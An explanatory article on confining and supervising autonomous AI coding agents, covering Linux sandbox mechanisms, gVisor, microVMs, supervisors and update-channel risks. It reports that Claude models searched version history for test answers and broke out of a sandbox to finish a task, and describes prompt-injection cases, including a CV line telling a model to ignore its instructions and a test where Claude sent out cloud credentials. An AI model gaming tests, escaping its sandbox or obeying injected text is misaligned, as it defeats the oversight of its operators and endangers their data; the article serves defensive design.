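# Sandboxing and supervising autonomous AI agents, and the risks of updating the supervisor

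## What sandboxes and supervisors do for AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, such as commands to a computer's operating system, and carries them out through tools. A coding agent reads a software project, edits its files, runs the tests, reads the output and tries again. An organisation that runs many agents can confine each one in a sandbox, a set of enforced limits on what the agent's work can read, write, run and contact. A separate long-running program, the supervisor, creates the sandboxes and starts, watches and stops the work inside them. Because the supervisor needs more authority than the agents it manages, an attacker who takes it over gains far more than one who takes over an agent. An attacker who can send out a new version of the supervisor gains more still.

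### How an agent job differs from an ordinary program

A job is one run of an agent on one task, with its own processes, files and permissions. A reviewer can read an ordinary program's instructions before it runs and grant only the permissions they call for. Nobody can do that for a job, because the model writes each command during the run, based on what the last one returned. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on confining agents under Linux, lists what agents routinely execute without human review: shell commands that the model proposes, scripts from package registries (public stores of reusable code), build steps that go through outside tool servers, and plugins from third-party marketplaces. A better product would still generate commands as it runs. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that an agent that develops software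 by testing it has to write code and run it to see the results.

Text that the agent reads can also change what it does. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview, and the model may comply. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Databases have a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by passing commands and data separately. David C doubts that language models will ever have such a fix, because they only predict the next piece of text and don't inherently distinguish instructions from data. Coding agents read a lot of text written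 by strangers. The sources NVIDIA lists are code repositories, proposed changes to them, version histories, instruction files for agents and responses from outside tools.

David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and assuming that an attacker may be able to do anything the model's tools can do. Limits on the model's actions then have to come from ordinary deterministic software outside the model.

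An alternative is to have a person approve each action. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, began that way with its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of the requests. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic also says that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them, but it publishes no measurement of attention. The company has since handed many approvals to an automatic classifier, which lets about 17% of overeager actions through.

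A check inside the agent's own software can inspect a command before it starts, but as NVIDIA explains, the software can't monitor what happens once that command launches another program. Limits set at the operating system level also cover the launched program.

### The parts of a computer that a sandbox relies on

A process is a running program together with its memory and the identity that determines its permissions. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the hardware and manages every process. To open a file or send data over the network, a process has to make a system call, which the Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* describes as the fundamental interface between an application and the kernel. Course notes from Wellesley College compare a system call to a request, unlike an ordinary function call, which they compare to an undeniable demand. When a process makes a system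 call, the processor switches into kernel mode, and the kernel checks that the request is well-formed, valid and allowed before acting on it.

A sandbox can use that check to restrict a job, because the job must pass it to reach any file or network connection. Attackers can also target the check. shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) says Linux has roughly 340 system calls, with tens of millions of lines of code behind them, and a bug in any call that the job can reach may let the job get past the check.

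Privilege is the authority that the kernel grants to a process. According to the manual page *capabilities(7)*, traditional Unix systems distinguish privileged processes, which run as the user "root" and bypass all the kernel's permission checks, from unprivileged processes, which are subject to all of them. A job should have as little privilege as its task allows. A host supervisor usually needs more because it has to set limits on other processes and stop them.

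A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a real one, the host, and has its own kernel. Programs inside it make system calls to this guest kernel, so a bug in that kernel does not by itself give them access to the host. A sandbox can share the host's kernel or use a separate one.

A sandbox's trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for the sandbox to be secure. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware and firmware. For a simple sandbox, the TCB includes the processor, the host's kernel and the host supervisor. A flaw in any part of the TCB can defeat the sandbox, so designers try to make it smaller. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses special processor features to remove the host's operating system from the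 TCB, though the hardware, the firmware and a protected virtual machine that holds the supervisor remain in it.

Updates also depend on digital signatures. A publisher computes a signature from a file with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the file and that nobody has modified it since. A signed update can still be faulty, and a thief with the secret key can sign a malicious one.

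### One job from request to result

Suppose a company has 50 hosts, and each host runs 10 coding-agent jobs at a time under one host supervisor. An engineer there wants an agent to replace an outdated library in the billing program.

Her request goes to the control plane, the remote service that sends jobs, settings and updates to the supervisors on all 50 hosts. The control plane checks who she is, finds a host with room and sends it a job description that lists the project to copy, the memory and time limits, and the internet addresses the job may contact. The host supervisor on that machine creates a sandbox with those limits, then starts a guest supervisor inside it. The guest supervisor is a small program that launches and tracks the job's processes on instructions from outside the sandbox.

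The harness now takes over the conversation with the model. It is a loop that calls the model, passes on the model's tool requests and returns the results, and in this company it runs outside the sandbox. It sends the engineer's request to the model, which replies with a request to run the existing tests. The harness passes this request to the host supervisor, which relays it to the guest supervisor. The guest supervisor starts the tests as a new process and sends the output back along the same path. The harness adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again.

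A few rounds later, the model requests the new version of the library. All of the sandbox's outgoing traffic goes through an intermediary called an egress proxy, which allows the download because the package registry is on the job's list. If an installation script in the package then tries to reach a server that isn't on the list, the proxy blocks the connection, whether or not the model had any part in the attempt.

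When the model reports that it has finished, the harness ends the loop. The host supervisor copies out the changed files, stops whatever is still running, deletes the sandbox and notifies the control plane. The engineer receives a proposed change to review.

Commercial products divide the work similarly. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that at first kept the harness, the session log and the model's code in one container, a group of processes with its own view of files and network. The model's code therefore ran beside the service's credentials, and an attacker could get them by injecting a prompt that led the model to read its own environment. Anthropic then moved the harness out of the container and made the credentials inaccessible from the sandbox. The harness now calls the container like any other tool, sending a name and an input and receiving text back.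 If the container dies, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model, which can ask for a new container.

OpenAI's *Architecture* describes a similar split, in which OpenAI runs the harness and commands run in a separate environment. Either OpenAI or the customer can manage that environment. A customer who supplies their own has to start it, reconnect it and shut it down, which is much of the host supervisor's work.

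Descriptions of OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, differ on where the supervisor runs. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* puts a supervisor inside every sandbox, where it starts before the agent, fetches its settings from the control plane and launches the agent as a restricted process. This is a guest supervisor that enforces controls. Abdollahi and colleagues instead describe the supervisor and the sandbox as running in separate containers or similar units, with only a small unprivileged broker beside the agent. The two accounts may reflect different versions. The difference matters for security because a supervisor's controls are only as strong as the barrier between it and the agent.

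### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the risks of running agents into three groups by where the harm begins. In user misuse, a person directs the agent to do something harmful, through malice or carelessness. The engineer in the example might tell the agent to get around an annoying security check. In model misbehaviour, the agent takes a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen Claude models search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and break out of a sandbox to complete a task. It expects more capable models to make fewer obvious mistakes but to find more ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. In an external attack, an outsider reaches the agent through its tools, files or network connections, or attacks the software around it. For example, a stranger might plant instructions in the README file of a library that the agent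 reads.

Real cases can combine all of these. In February 2026, as part of an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt to run. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. An attacker wrote the instructions, but a careless user submitted them, so they looked to the model like a legitimate request. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack, namely blocking the outgoing traffic and restricting access to the credentials file.

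Such limits work even if nobody knows the cause, but they don't prevent harm within the permitted area. An agent with permission to edit the billing program can still damage it, so the company also needs review and backups.

### One job, ten jobs, five hundred jobs

An attacker gains more by compromising a host supervisor than by compromising a single job. An attacker who compromises one job in the example controls whatever its sandbox contains and can reach whatever its proxy allows, but the other 499 jobs keep running. A host supervisor has authority over every sandbox on its machine, so an attacker who controls it can lift the limits on all 10 jobs there, read their files and start new jobs with no limits. Abdollahi and colleagues note that an agent that compromises its supervisor can also alter the logs.

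The update channel delivers new supervisor code, images, policies or keys to hosts. An attacker who controls it doesn't need to break any sandbox, because the hosts install the replacement supervisor themselves. If a company runs 10 jobs on each of 50 hosts, this exposes all 500 jobs and every job the company starts afterwards.

| What the attacker controls | Jobs exposed | What the company can still do |
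|---|---|---|
| One job | 1 | Stop the job through the host supervisor and read its logs |
| One host supervisor | 10 | Cut off the host, if something other than that supervisor reveals the problem |
| The update channel | 500 | Isolate and reinstall hosts by some route that does not use the channel |

These figures show how many jobs each kind of compromise reaches, but risk also depends on how often each happens. Suppose that attackers compromise one job a month somewhere in the company. Losing a host supervisor once every 10 months would affect the same number of jobs over time, as would losing the update channel once every 500 months, or about 42 years. The job count probably understates the harm from losing a supervisor or the update channel, because the company also loses the means to detect the attack and repair the damage. It can also understate the harm from a single compromised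 job. If that job adds a hidden flaw to the billing program, the flaw may hurt every customer once the company ships the change.

The boundaries between the cases are only as reliable as the software that enforces them. A job that exploits a bug in the host's kernel can move from the case in the table's first row to the case in the second. A job can sometimes cross a boundary without exploiting a bug. According to Anthropic, a privileged process outside Claude Code's sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get a command run unsandboxed. The example company's host supervisor should therefore refuse any job's request to loosen its own limits.

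Giving every job its own supervisor, as OpenShell does, reduces the middle figure from 10 to 1 for a fault confined to one supervisor, though all 10 jobs may still share the host's kernel. The top figure stays the same as long as one service instructs them all. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell's control plane can change network rules and deliver credentials to running sandboxes, but changing file and process limits requires a new sandbox. An attacker who could alter only those live settings would still reach every running job, but could not remove the file limits already in force.

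A much smaller setup can do without most of this machinery. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a sandbox for one developer on one machine, deliberately built without the control plane or supervisor that shared services need. The agent works on its own copy of the project and has no writable path back to the original. Because there is no fleet to update, an attacker also has no update channel through which to reach 500 jobs.

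## Confining an agent that shares the host's kernel

The most lightweight sandbox runs a job on the host's own kernel and configures that kernel to deny more of the job's requests than usual. Linux has five separate mechanisms for this, and a sandbox usually combines several of them.

### What each Linux mechanism restricts

A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of something that the whole machine normally shares. The Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* lists eight types. A job in its own mount namespace can have a directory tree without the host's home directories. In its own network namespace it has separate network devices, or none, and in its own process-ID namespace it can't see the programs running outside. Creating any type except a user namespace requires a broad privilege called CAP_SYS_ADMIN. A process can be root inside a user namespace while remaining an ordinary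 user outside it.

shayon.dev calls namespaces "visibility walls", because a job behind them still makes its system calls to the same kernel. They can also fail when the kernel works correctly. In January 2024, researchers disclosed that runc, the standard program for starting containers, did not close one of its own open files before it handed control to the container. Code in the container could reach the host's files through it, although the mount namespace was intact. A host supervisor should therefore close everything it has open before a job's first command runs.

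A control group, or cgroup, limits how much a job can use. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) describes a mechanism that organises processes in a hierarchy and distributes resources among them. The supervisor puts the job's first process in a group, and the job's later processes join it. The kernel limits the memory, processor time and number of processes for the group as a whole. A job that reaches its process limit can't start another process. These limits stop a runaway test from starving the other nine jobs on the host, but they don't restrict which files the job can read.

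Linux divides root's authority into separate units called capabilities. The supervisor removes the ones a job doesn't need and also has to stop the job from getting them back. Some programs run with their owner's authority no matter who starts them, so a job could regain privileges by launching one. A process can prevent this for itself and all its descendants by setting a flag called no_new_privs.

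Seccomp restricts the system calls a process can make. Before the job starts, its launcher installs a small filter program, which the kernel runs at every call. According to the Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*, the filter receives the call's number, the processor architecture and up to six arguments. The filter's return value determines whether the kernel runs the call, returns an error, kills the process, or forwards the call to a supervisor that decides how to handle it. Child processes inherit the filter. The manual strongly recommends listing permitted calls instead of forbidden ones, because someone has to update a list of forbidden calls whenever the kernel adds a dangerous one.

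A seccomp filter can't check the name of a file that a process is trying to open, because the process gives the kernel the memory address of the name and filters can't follow addresses. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains that this restriction protects against a race in which a program changes the data after the check but before the kernel uses it. A filter can therefore stop a job from opening any files, but it can't allow one directory and forbid another. The same page warns that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox."

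Landlock fills that gap. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, sets out the procedure:

1. The process creates a ruleset that names the kinds of action to forbid by default, such as writing to files or opening TCP connections.
2. It adds rules that allow some of those actions again, beneath particular directories or to particular TCP ports.
3. It sets no_new_privs.
4. It applies the ruleset to itself.

From then on, neither the process nor anything it starts can remove the restriction. They can add more rulesets, up to 16 in total, and an access succeeds only if every ruleset allows it.

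Landlock has gaps of its own. Its file rules don't cover files the process opened before the rules took effect, and they can't restrict some actions, such as changing a file's permissions or owner. Its network rules can restrict which ports a process uses, but not which machines it connects to. Older kernels also support fewer restrictions. Salaün advises programs to check the kernel's version and apply whatever it supports, which is sensible for an application that has to run on many kernel versions. But a host supervisor that followed this advice could run the same job with fewer restrictions on an outdated host, perhaps without anyone noticing. Sandlock, the agent sandbox described below, won't start on a kernel older than Linux 6.12.

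### Bubblewrap, Seatbelt and containers

Bubblewrap is a Linux launcher that applies some of these mechanisms to a single command. It builds a mount namespace that contains only the directories the user names, can cut off the network with a network namespace, and can load a seccomp filter. *Sandlock* reports that Bubblewrap starts in about 30 milliseconds and has no rules for individual hosts. An operator who wants to allow some sites and block others has to add a proxy.

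Seatbelt is the macOS equivalent, in which a launcher gives the operating system a policy to enforce. According to shayon.dev, the coding tool Cursor writes a Seatbelt policy for each workspace on a Mac and uses Landlock with seccomp on Linux. Cursor's agent can read most of the disk and write to the workspace and a temporary directory, but it needs approval to write elsewhere or use the network. OpenAI's Codex CLI has a similar default. As of February 2026, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI shipped with their sandboxes switched off.

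An ordinary container combines namespaces, a cgroup, reduced capabilities and a seccomp filter with an image, which is a packaged directory tree containing the programs the job needs. Docker's default filter blocks 40 to 50 of Linux's roughly 340 system calls. Running a container in privileged mode removes the filter, the limits on capabilities and the isolation from the host's devices. Developers sometimes use this mode to get the one capability they need to build a second sandbox inside the container. According to shayon.dev, the result is probably weaker than a standard container.

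### A policy for the billing job

The engineer's job in the example company has to replace a library in the billing program and run the tests. Its host supervisor could apply this policy:

| Resource | What the job may do | What the kernel refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | Read system programs and libraries, and its own copy of the project | Home directories, cloud credentials, other jobs' files |
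| Writing files | Write to the project copy and a private temporary directory | Everything else, and the agent's configuration files inside the project |
| System calls | Make the calls that compilers and tests need | Mounting filesystems, tracing other processes, loading kernel modules |
| Connections | Connect to the egress proxy | Every other address |
| Resources | Use 4 GB of memory and 200 processes | Anything beyond those limits |

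The supervisor first creates the cgroup and namespaces and mounts the permitted directories. It must mount them before applying Landlock, because a process under Landlock's file rules can't change mounts. It then drops capabilities, applies Landlock, installs the seccomp filter and starts the guest supervisor, which inherits all the limits. Landlock alone can't enforce the connection rule, because it would allow connections to the proxy's port on any machine, so the proxy must be the network namespace's only route out.

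The exception for configuration files is also hard to express in Landlock, because a rule that allows writing to a directory covers everything beneath it, and another rule in the same ruleset can't exclude one file. The supervisor could mount those files read-only instead. Having the harness load its configuration from outside the project copy would be simpler still, since changes to the configuration files in the copy would then have no effect.

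Suppose an installation script in the new library tries to add a line to a user's shell start-up file so that the attacker's code runs at the next login. The script makes a system call to open the file for writing. The seccomp filter allows the call because compilers and tests use it too. The kernel then looks up the path, finds no home directory in the job's mount namespace, and returns "No such file or directory". If an operator had mounted the home directory by mistake, Landlock would still block the write with "Permission denied", because no rule along the path allows it.

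In both cases the file is unchanged and the script keeps running. The installation probably fails, and the model receives the error like any other output. It might then try an older version of the library or look for another way to make the write succeed.

The attempt may leave no trace in the host's logs. By default, Landlock doesn't log refusals for programs that a launcher starts after applying the rules. The launcher can turn this logging on, though Salaün warns that programs which often break the rules will make the important entries hard to find. The logging is probably still worth turning on for agent jobs, because a refused write to a start-up file may be the first sign of an attack. An attempt to use the missing home directory produces no Landlock refusal, so the supervisor would have to find it in the job's own output.

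### Sandlock

A fixed policy has to allow everything a job needs at any stage. Installing the library takes network access, for example, but running the tests afterwards may not. *Sandlock*, published in May 2026, describes a tool that runs on developers' own machines and can tighten the policy during a run. The tool is meant to work without root, start in under 10 milliseconds, let the surrounding application adjust the policy live, pass data between stages with different limits, and make file changes reversible.

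Sandlock divides the decisions between the kernel and a small supervisor. The kernel alone enforces rules that don't depend on what happens during the run, such as which directories the job may write to. For the other rules, seccomp forwards particular system calls to the supervisor. When the job tries to connect to a host, the supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy and uses it to connect the job's socket itself, so the job can't substitute another address after the check. When the job starts a program and the supervisor needs to read the arguments, it first freezes every process that could alter them, and refuses the call if it can't.

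The application can use these events to change the limits. For example, it might withdraw network access for the rest of the run when the test program starts. A program's name is only a cue for tightening the rules, since hostile code can use another name. Sandlock can also hold back a job's file changes until someone accepts or discards them, but it can't undo anything the job sent over the network.

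A developer can split a task into a chain of stages, so that one stage reads private data but has no network access, and another uses the network but can't open the private files. A compromised first stage still controls the data it passes on, and the developer has to work out how to divide the task safely.

The division also limits what a faulty or compromised supervisor can do to a running job. The supervisor can't remove Landlock rules already in force, but it can approve forwarded calls that it should refuse, or open a forbidden file itself and pass it to the job. If the supervisor stops, forwarded calls return an error, according to the Linux man-pages, so the job loses those operations but doesn't gain unrestricted access.

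On the designers' workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, for a total of about 6. Docker took roughly 44 times as long, or about a quarter of a second. A job that ran each of 1,000 commands in a new sandbox would spend about 6 seconds starting them with Sandlock and more than 4 minutes with Docker. The example company creates only one sandbox per job, so Sandlock would save it about a quarter of a second each time.

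The designers also tested Redis, a database server. With only fixed rules in place, it handled about 75,200 writes a second under Sandlock, compared with 75,500 without it. Docker reached about 76% of the unsandboxed speed. When the supervisor had to handle each network message, the median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, compared with 19 under Docker. The added delay hardly matters to an agent that waits 100 milliseconds or more for a model's reply.

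There is less evidence on security. *Sandlock* reports ten checks, such as reading a forbidden directory or connecting to an unlisted host, and all ten gave the result the policy required. Each check was a direct attempt at a forbidden or permitted action, and none involved trying to get around the rules. *Sandlock* calls its evaluation preliminary and excludes kernel vulnerabilities from its threat model. It also concedes that its memory limits, which the supervisor enforces by counting requests, are weaker than cgroups against hostile code.

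### What the approval figures measure

A sandbox also reduces how often a person has to approve an action. Claude Code at first required approval before every write, shell command or network connection, and users approved roughly 93% of requests. Anthropic then added an optional sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, in which the agent can write inside the workspace without approval and has no network access by default. The number of approval prompts fell by 84%.

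About 16 of every 100 prompts therefore remained. If the 93% approval rate applied before the change, users had been refusing about 7 of the 100. The two percentages don't show whether all 7 are among the 16 that remain. If they are, the sandbox removed only prompts that users would have approved anyway. If not, some actions that users used to refuse may now run without a prompt, inside the sandbox's limits.

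The 93% figure shows that approval seldom changed what the agent did, but not how often users let something dangerous through. To measure that, a researcher would have to mix in requests known to be harmful and count the approvals. Anthropic also found that experienced users auto-approved about twice as often as new users but interrupted the agent more often. They may have shifted from checking single requests to watching the agent's general direction, which becomes harder to follow as agents write longer commands.

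The 84% reduction in prompts measures convenience, since a company could reach 100% by deleting the prompts and adding no sandbox. Anthropic doesn't report how many accidents or successful attacks occurred before and after the change, or describe the sample behind either percentage. Cursor's sandbox cut interruptions by about 40%, according to shayon.dev, but the smaller reduction doesn't mean it is less safe than Claude Code's.

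Once the prompts are gone, security depends on what the policy allows. The default Anthropic describes restricts writes to the workspace but allows reads outside it, so a credentials file elsewhere on the disk may remain readable, and the network block has to stop the agent from sending out the file's contents. NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the workspace as well.

### Tools that run outside the sandbox

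These limits apply only to processes inside the sandbox, and NVIDIA reports that many products put only shell commands there. The agent's file-editing and search tools often run in the main application, along with hooks (commands the application runs automatically at certain events) and local tool servers, which commonly connect to the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). If the file editor can change a hook's settings file, the application may later run the altered hook with the user's full permissions, even though the sandbox blocks the agent's shell from writing to that file.

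NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* draws on six months of tests by the company's attack team. It warns that even an agent with no shell can cause an attacker's code to run, because another program may execute a file that the agent wrote. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of a related problem in Claude Code, where code ran before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, the application ran a hook from a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. A sandbox around the agent's shell would not have covered that hook, because the application itself started it. Anthropic now delays reading such settings until the user accepts.

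Application code that checks file paths itself can also make mistakes. A link inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it, so the code has to follow the link before checking the path. The kernel avoids this mistake by applying Landlock's rules to the file it actually opens.

NVIDIA considers three controls mandatory:

- Block network connections except to known, approved destinations.
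- Block writes outside the workspace, at the level of the operating system.
- Block the agent from writing to its own configuration files and extensions, including those inside the workspace. The application must not offer to approve such a change, and users have to make it by hand.

To close the gap, NVIDIA recommends running the whole application in the sandbox, including its hooks, tool servers and file tools. It also proposes an order for settling exceptions. Company-wide prohibitions come first, and no user can override them. The agent may then read and write in its workspace, except for configuration files, and use a short list of specific extras, such as one key that the task needs. Anything else needs a person's approval every time, because an attacker could exploit a remembered approval later. The example company's jobs run with nobody present to give approval, so its supervisor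 should refuse such requests.

Because the company's harness runs outside the sandbox, it should send file edits through the guest supervisor, as it does shell commands. Tool servers are harder to move inside. Anthropic first ran them in the virtual machine of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, but later took them out because they were hard to audit, they broke when the virtual machine changed, and some needed programs on the host. Anthropic now treats them like any other software that a user chooses to install, so their safety depends on that choice. *Sandlock* suggests a compromise in which the server stays outside but runs each tool request as a separate process with its own limits.

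### The shared kernel

The main objection to all these sandboxes is that one kernel flaw can defeat them. Docker's default filter still allows about 300 system calls, which an attacker can search for flaws. NVIDIA warns that code run by an agent can target such flaws directly and take over the whole machine.

Defenders reply that some users face a different threat. According to shayon.dev, the typical worry on a developer's laptop is a mostly helpful but sometimes careless agent that might read the wrong key or write outside the project. File and network rules catch those mistakes with little overhead. *Sandlock* makes the same case for developers' machines, but recommends a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, when hostile code from several customers runs on the same host.

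Low overhead is a weaker reason to use these mechanisms than it seems. NVIDIA points out that the overhead of virtualisation is often modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model, and a sandbox that lasts for a whole job starts only once. Fine-grained rules are a better reason, but a virtual machine can apply the same rules inside its own kernel. Assuming that an agent is merely careless also calls for caution, since Anthropic has seen its models break out of a sandbox to finish a task.

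The example company's jobs install packages from strangers, and each job shares a host with nine others, so attackers have a practical way to get code onto the company's hosts. The company should give each job its own kernel and keep the finer rules inside it. Sharing the kernel is easier to justify for a developer running one agent on her own laptop, provided that she keeps her credentials out of the agent's reach and reviews its changes.

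## Giving the agent a separate kernel: gVisor, microVMs and full virtual machines

A sandbox with its own kernel handles most of a job's system calls without passing them to the host's kernel. gVisor, an open-source project from Google, runs a substitute kernel as an ordinary program on the host. A microVM simulates very few devices, while a full virtual machine simulates a complete computer. All three still rely on some host code but differ in how much of it a hostile job can reach.

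### One file request by three routes

Suppose the engineer's job opens a test file in its copy of the billing program. In an ordinary container, the host's kernel handles the whole request.

Under gVisor the request takes a longer route, which shayon.dev describes:

1. gVisor intercepts the system call and hands it to the Sentry, its user-space kernel (a program that answers a job's system calls in place of the host's kernel).
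2. The Sentry works out what the job is asking for and whether the job may have it.
3. If the file is on the host, the Sentry asks the Gofer, a separate process that handles files on its behalf.
4. The Gofer opens the file through the host's kernel, and the Sentry returns the result to the job.

The Sentry implements about 200 Linux system calls in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors, and makes only about 70 kinds of system call to the host. A hostile job would have to exploit a bug in the Sentry and then attack the host through that smaller set. Abdollahi and colleagues cite earlier research that found such bugs in gVisor's network code.

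Firecracker is a small program that runs microVMs, and Amazon's Lambda service uses it to separate customers' code. When a job in a Firecracker microVM asks to read a file, the microVM's own complete Linux kernel looks up the path on a virtual disk. If the file's contents are already in the guest's memory, the request ends there. Otherwise the guest kernel requests blocks of data from the virtual disk. The processor switches to KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines, and KVM passes the request to Firecracker. Firecracker reads the blocks from a disk image on the host and returns them, so the host's kernel never has to interpret a path that the job chose.

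The job can still attack KVM and Firecracker's few simulated devices. According to shayon.dev, these have far less code than the kernel that containers share.

A full virtual machine handles the request in much the same way until the request reaches the program that simulates the hardware. QEMU, a common choice, can simulate graphics cards, network cards, disk controllers and many other devices, each of which needs code to interpret what the guest sends it. The billing tests would never use a simulated display, but hostile code that has taken over the guest kernel can send data to any device that is present. Edera's *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum* points out that QEMU's device code is written in C, which does little to prevent memory errors. Edera sells a competing product, but its description of QEMU is fair.

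*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. The platform runs most software-engineering tasks in containers and security-sensitive ones in Firecracker microVMs. It keeps full virtual machines for Android and graphical software, which need the extra hardware.

### Kata Containers, libkrun and WebAssembly

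Kata Containers lets existing container tools start containers inside lightweight virtual machines. The operator chooses which program simulates the hardware, and Edera notes that the default is QEMU. An assessor who finds "Kata" in a supplier's documents therefore has to ask which program it uses. Kata can also share files with the guest through the virtiofs protocol. Each time the guest opens a shared file, it sends a file request to the host, so the host's file-serving code is exposed too.

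libkrun is a library with which a program can start a small virtual machine inside its own process, on Linux or macOS. That suits tools for developers' laptops, but the operator has to confine the surrounding process as well.

A program in a WebAssembly runtime can't make system calls. It can call only the functions that the host supplies, so it can't open files unless the host supplies a function for that. Compatibility is limited because developers have to compile their software for WebAssembly first. According to a February 2026 update on shayon.dev, Python and popular packages such as NumPy already run there. The billing project probably wouldn't, since its jobs also need a shell, a compiler and a package installer. WebAssembly works better for a small tool whose developers control how they build it.

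### Why root can be acceptable inside gVisor

In April 2026, Pluto Security examined Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, by having an agent run commands inside its own sandbox. The commands ran as root, and the system reported no seccomp filter. In an ordinary container, this would be a serious weakness, because the agent could send unfiltered system calls to the host's kernel as a privileged user. Pluto Security concluded that Anthropic had chosen this arrangement deliberately, with gVisor as the security boundary.

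The choice makes sense because the Sentry, not the host's kernel, controls what root may do. Perot and Chen (2026) explain in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* that root inside a gVisor sandbox has no root-like access to the host. A container can hold every Linux capability inside gVisor without gaining any on the host, which Perot and Chen use to run Docker itself in a sandbox. A coding agent can likewise install system packages without special arrangements. The missing filter is also less alarming than it looks, because the Sentry produces the status file that Pluto Security read, and that file doesn't show the limits on the Sentry's own calls to the host.

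Without a filter inside the sandbox, a hostile job can attack more Sentry functions. Root can also normally stop or alter other processes in the same sandbox, which may include the guest supervisor, so the harness should trust the guest supervisor's reports no more than the agent's own output. If several jobs share one gVisor sandbox, shayon.dev recommends separating them with namespaces, a seccomp filter and reduced privileges inside it. The example company instead gives each job its own sandbox.

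The design also depends on the job running under gVisor. If a faulty setting made a host start the same image as an ordinary container, the job would run as root on the host's kernel with no filter. The host supervisor should check the runtime before starting a job and refuse if it isn't gVisor.

### Start-up, speed and memory

Starting a virtual machine takes more work than starting a container. *Aquifer* (2026), a paper on restoring microVMs quickly, explains that the host has to set up memory, virtual processors, disks and network interfaces for each microVM because microVMs can't share them. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that gives every agent job its own Firecracker microVM. It cites a 2020 paper on Firecracker for a boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds.

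*Readie* (2026) notes that after booting, a sandbox still has to load the libraries and data that the code needs, which adds to the wait. Platforms can shorten both steps by restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a virtual machine that has already started.

gVisor's main cost comes during the run. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment in healthcare, reports 2 to 5 extra milliseconds for each new network connection and a 20 to 40% overhead on reading files in sequence. It considers this acceptable because the agents there spend 500 to 3,000 milliseconds waiting for each model reply. The reasoning holds less well for a coding agent. A build that reads thousands of source files may spend much longer on files than on the model, so the company should time its own test suite under gVisor before choosing it.

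gVisor may also fail to run some software. *Sandlock* warns of trouble with build tools that depend on fine details of system calls. Perot and Chen, who write for the gVisor project, ran Chrome, Docker and three agent harnesses in it. They had to give some containers fixed network addresses because gVisor didn't support Docker Compose's usual way of finding them by name.

Memory use is probably the biggest drawback of giving every job a virtual machine. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek's platform has about 250 TB of memory across nearly 160 machines, or about 1.56 TB per machine. One machine can hold up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. Dividing its memory by those numbers gives a rough estimate of 0.49 GB per container and 1.95 GB per microVM.

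At that density, the example company's 500 jobs would need about 244 GB as containers and 977 GB as microVMs. The difference is 733 GB, or about 15 GB on each of the 50 hosts. Both totals include the memory that the jobs use. The difference probably overstates the memory that virtualisation adds, because DeepSeek gives microVMs to different and perhaps heavier tasks, and something other than memory may limit how many fit on a machine. The company's policy allows each job up to 4 GB, so a supervisor that reserved the full amount for every job would reserve 2,000 GB with either design.

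*Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) explains why microVMs can keep memory that their processes have freed. When a process in a container exits, the host's kernel can reuse its memory. In a microVM, the guest's kernel marks the memory as free, but the host may keep it assigned to the virtual machine. Suppose ten jobs share a host, and each needs 3 GB while it runs its tests and 0.5 GB otherwise. If they run their tests one at a time, they never need more than 7.5 GB in total, but their ten microVMs could end up holding 30 GB.

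Wu and colleagues' system keeps each tool's memory in a separate region and returns that region to the host when the tool exits. In replays of recorded runs of six tasks under three coding harnesses, it used 34 to 45% less memory than ordinary Firecracker, and the harnesses took 1 to 5% longer. The company can't apply the 45% figure directly to its 977 GB, because the measurements leave out the memory that each virtual machine holds from the start, and because Wu and colleagues ran the harness inside the microVM, whereas the company runs it outside. The system also changes Firecracker, which adds to the code that has to be secure.

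### SideKernel

Memory overhead matters less on a laptop that runs one agent, where the bigger obstacle may be that developers don't use a sandbox at all. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 ran their agents in a sandbox at the time of the survey and 35 never had. Most of the 35 said they had never considered it. Prasakis recruited respondents through his professional contacts, a start-up community and a university course, and a third of the agent users worked in security, so he expects sandbox use to be even less common among developers generally.

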